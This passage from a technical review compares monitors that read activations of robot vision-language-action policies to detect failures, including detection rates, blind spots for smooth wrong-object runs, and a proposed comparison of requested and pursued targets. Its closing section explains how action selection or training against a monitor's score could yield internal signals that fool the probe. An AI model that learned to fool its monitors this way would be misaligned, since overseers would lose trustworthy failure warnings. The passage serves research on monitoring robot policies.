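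Reading attention also helped less than the detection rates suggest, because its advantage over reading actions alone came from a single policy, OpenVLA. When the researchers applied the same alignment rule to actions alone, it detected about 48 of OpenVLA's 67 failures, ten fewer than OGAM. Across the other three policies, both versions detected 48 of 51 failures.

OGAM also relied on the simulator's exact outlines of objects. Replacing these with outlines from image-recognition models reduced detection by at most five percentage points, although the simulator still supplied the gripper's outline.

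### Detecting slow progress

The monitor in *Progress Probes $P^2$* takes in activations from π0.5's vision-language backbone and averages them over all tokens. Its authors trained a linear probe on successful demonstrations to predict the fraction of the task that remains,

$$\zeta_t=1-\frac tT,$$

where $T$ is the length of the demonstration. The labels require no human judgement, and training requires no failures. If successful runs last $\mu_T$ steps on average, the monitor's score is the difference between the probe's prediction $\hat\zeta_t$ and the fraction that should remain:

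$$s(\tau_t)=\hat\zeta_t-\left(1-\frac{t}{\mu_T}\right).$$

The alarm sounds at $T_\delta$, when this score first exceeds the threshold $\delta$. Suppose successful runs average 100 steps and $\delta=0.2$. At step 60, 40% of the task should remain. If the probe predicts 70%, the score is $0.7-0.4=0.3$, which exceeds $\delta$, so the alarm sounds. A robot ahead of schedule never triggers the alarm.

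The researchers tested the monitor on 600 simulated episodes, half of them failures. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC was 0.91 for whole episodes and 0.90 when the probe had been trained only on other tasks. Its warnings came fairly late, however. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor had detected 19% of failures by halfway through the episode and 64% by the end.

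They also tested the monitor on a real robot, scoring both whole episodes and individual moments. For moments, the AUROC was 0.81 on unseen tasks. The paper reports 0.78 when training included all six tasks, although the results for the six tasks average 0.72. One of them, pouring coffee beans, scored 0.26, far worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that the activations may barely change when a failure is hard to see.

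Some of the signal comes from the scene rather than the controller. In simulation, a probe on PaliGemma, the general vision-language model on which π0.5 is based, scored 0.88, compared with 0.93 for a probe on π0.5. PaliGemma was not trained on robot actions, so its activations can't represent which target the controller has chosen, but they can still reveal that a task is going badly.

### Learning from failed runs

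*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to detect failures from the activations of a VLA's final layer, using both successful and failed runs. One version scores each step between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores over the episode. Training lowers the total for successful runs and raises it for failed ones. *SAFE* then uses successful runs to set an alarm threshold that varies over time.

This design was motivated by a map of one policy's activations, in which failed runs of different tasks moved into the same region. The detector's AUROC averaged 0.81 on tasks from its training set and 0.78 on unseen tasks over four simulated tests. The best alternative scored 0.74 on unseen tasks.

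SAFE gives every moment of a failed run the label "failure", even if the robot did everything correctly until the end. Park and colleagues designed Hide-and-Seek to find the telling moments without anyone labelling them. It takes in activations from the part of the policy that produces actions, and a small recurrent network scores each short stretch from 0 to 1. For a failed run $f$ and a successful run $s$, the main training loss is

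$$\max\Big(0,\;m-\max_t s^{f}_t+\max_t s^{s}_t\Big).$$

With a margin of $m=1$, a peak score of 0.8 in the failed run and 0.3 in the successful one give a loss of 0.5. Training reduces the loss by pushing the peaks apart. Another loss term encourages scores in a failed run to be higher after their sharpest rise than before it.

The table shows balanced accuracy on unseen tasks. The SAFE figures are for the version described above, which did better on unseen tasks than SAFE's recurrent version.

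| Policy and test | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 78% | 83% |
| π0, LIBERO | 80% | 89% |
| π0.5, VLABench simulation | 64% | 71% |
| π0.5, real robot, cubes | 80% | 91% |
| π0.5, real robot, kitchen objects | 88% | 97% |

These results are averages over thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful runs. Because mismatches are rare in regular use, such thresholds would produce many false alarms for each mismatch.

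Hide-and-Seek gave little advance warning. On unseen LIBERO tasks, its alarms preceded the start of the failure by an average of 2% of the episode for OpenVLA and 5% for π0. GPT-5.2 marked when each failure began, and human raters agreed with 91% of its judgements. By the time of the alarm, the robot has often already made its mistake, though a warning can still prevent a dropped object from causing further trouble.

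### Why a failure detector can miss a mismatch

A controller may fetch the wrong crate and still be on schedule. At step 60 of a 100-step task, it may be carrying the red crate to the dock while a progress probe correctly estimates that 40% of the usual movement remains, so the score is zero. A monitor of smoothness, such as Sentinel's consistency check, would not detect the error either.

Detectors trained on failures face a similar problem. In Jiang and colleagues' target-replacement trials, robots usually completed the familiar task with the object that nobody had requested. If the activations in such a run resemble those from successful runs of the familiar task, a detector would probably give it a low failure score. Training the detector on many competent but wrong runs labelled as failures could correct this. *CycleVLA* addresses the problem by instructing a vision-language model to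 look for "silent failures", such as interactions with the wrong object, as well as misalignment.

None of the four internal monitors has a reported detection rate for competent wrong-object runs.

| Monitor | Learns or calibrates from | Evidence on wrong-object cases |
|---|---|---|
| *OGAM* | Successful runs | One detailed example, and 87 unusual instructions without a measure of false alarms |
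| *Progress Probes $P^2$* | Successful runs | No separate test |
| *SAFE* | Successful and failed runs | No separate test; its examples show missed grasps, slips, freezing and unstable movements |
| Park and colleagues | Successful and failed runs | One example, in which the robot also dropped the object and stalled |

The example in Hide-and-Seek is hard to interpret because either the drop or the stall could have raised the score without any recognition that the object was wrong.

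OGAM's 87 unusual instructions come closest to the right test. They combine familiar actions and objects in new ways, and a language model judged 24 of them feasible. No policy completed any of those 24. OpenVLA carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training in 43 of the 87 episodes. The monitor rejected all 87, but a monitor that rejects everything would have scored just as well, because there were no successful runs to stop by mistake.

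In 23 of these episodes, the robot engaged the named object that best matched the request. Early in those episodes, that object's median attention share was 0.26, compared with 0.06 in the others. When one episode with engagement and one without were picked at random, the share was higher in the one with engagement 79% of the time. Early attention therefore gives some information about which object the robot will pursue, but not enough for a reliable alarm by itself.

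OGAM can also miss some errors because it groups the named objects together. In "put the bowl on the plate", both objects count as named, so attention to either one adds to $u$ in the same way. An arm that wrongly picks up the plate could look normal for much of the episode.

### Comparing the requested and pursued targets

A more direct monitor would decode both the target the higher level requests and the target the action module pursues, then raise an alarm if they disagreed for several readings in a row. This is a proposal, since none of the four monitors makes this comparison.

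Suppose the higher-level reading gives each object $o$ a probability $q_t(o)$ of being the requested one, and the action-module reading gives it a probability $p_t(o)$ of being the one pursued. A simple measure of disagreement is

$$d_t=1-\sum_o q_t(o)\,p_t(o).$$

If the request is for milk with probability 0.9 and ketchup with probability 0.1, while the arm is pursuing milk with probability 0.2 and ketchup with probability 0.8, then $d_t=1-(0.18+0.08)=0.74$. If the request and the arm's target both read as milk with probability 0.9 and ketchup with probability 0.1, $d_t$ is only 0.18. Unlike a progress score, this measure would be high if the robot smoothly fetched the ketchup instead of the milk.

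Researchers have already obtained both kinds of reading separately. Zhang and colleagues, summarising earlier studies, note that the target's identity and the task being executed can still be decoded from fine-tuned policies. In an explicit hierarchy, if the subgoal is a sentence, the monitor can read the requested target without a probe, but it still has to find the named object in the image.

The target the robot actually pursues is harder to read. An experimenter could train a probe on episodes labeled with the object the gripper first closed on. But if the robot always fetched the object named in the instruction, the probe could score perfectly by detecting the name. The training episodes must therefore include some in which the robot did not follow the instruction as well as some in which it did. Episodes from π0.5 would be suitable because the same instruction produced both outcomes.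 When Zhang and colleagues moved the alphabet soup, the robot reached it in 21 of 50 episodes.

For π0.5, an engineer could also build the comparison from quantities that Pathway-Separated Guidance already computes. The grounding effect $v_g$ is the part of the predicted velocity that depends on the grounding pathway, and for most of the ten objects tested it pointed towards the requested object. A monitor could compare it with the movement $p$ that the policy is about to make:

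$$\cos\theta=\frac{v_g\cdot p}{\lVert v_g\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}.$$

If the grounding effect points along $(1,0)$ and the planned movement is $(-0.6,0.8)$, the cosine is −0.6, which suggests the arm is going somewhere else. A single low value should not trigger an alarm, because the arm may need to go around an obstacle. Computing $v_g$ also requires extra passes through the policy.

Any such monitor should outperform a simpler one that extrapolates the arm's motion and identifies the object in its path. OGAM's results with actions alone suggest that the simpler monitor would be a strong baseline. Decoding the target is worthwhile only if it gives earlier or more reliable warnings than this baseline.

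### When the two readings would mislead

Attention is a poor substitute for either reading. In π0.5, attention from the object's name follows the moved object, even though the arm usually goes elsewhere. Attention from the action tokens tracks the movement more closely but doesn't reliably predict the destination. When Zhang and colleagues cut the direct pathway, reaches more than doubled, but the action tokens' attention to the moved object barely changed.

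That attention also weakens as the gripper gets further from the object, so low attention to the requested object early in an episode, when a warning would be most useful, may only mean that it is far away. OGAM's weighting by influence on the action might reduce these problems, but its tests did not include moved objects.

A probe can fail under the same change that misleads the policy. π0's attention does not follow a moved object, so a monitor that reads the requested location from π0's backbone might also give the object's old position. The two readings would then agree, and the monitor would not raise an alarm. In π0.5, the grounding effect for BBQ sauce had no reliable direction, so the comparison would be least useful for an object that the policy has difficulty locating.

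An external system that locates the object avoids this dependence but makes its own mistakes. When someone asked Li and colleagues' FIT-MAC for the bowl next to the cookie box, its vision-language model chose the bowl next to the ramekin, and the controller grasped that one. Comparing the model's target with the controller's would have missed this error, and would have raised a false alarm if the controller had gone to the correct bowl.

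Experimenters can look for such faults by changing the scene during a run. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested a probe for contact between gripper and object by stopping the arm and moving the simulated object in 1 cm steps until contact began or ended. Experimenters could similarly move the requested object while leaving the pursued one in place. If both readings are sound, the requested location should update and the pursued location should stay the same until the policy changes course.

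Even an accurate probe may read information that the policy does not use. Grant and colleagues check probes for action information by removing the component of the activations along the probe's direction $w$. For activations $z$, this gives

$$z'=z-\frac{w\cdot z}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

If the arm's destination changes after this edit, the policy was probably using something along that direction. An unchanged destination is less conclusive, as with other edits to activations.

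Using a monitor's score to choose actions can also make the monitor less reliable. Park and colleagues sampled several sets of actions from π0 at each decision and executed the one that Hide-and-Seek rated least likely to fail. The success rate rose from 83.4% to 87.4%, but they did not report whether the score could still detect the remaining failures.

Selection favours actions that the monitor wrongly approves. Suppose every candidate heads for the wrong crate, and the monitor has an independent 5% chance of approving each one. With ten candidates, the chance that it approves at least one is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, compared with 5% for a single candidate. If it approves any, the robot would execute one of them.

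Training the policy to lower the score would add more pressure, because the network could learn to produce internal signals that the probe reads as the requested target while the arm still goes to the old place. Engineers could keep another probe out of both training and action selection, and check whether its readings still match the object that the gripper reaches. That check would be weaker if both probes had learned from the same runs, because they might make the same errors.
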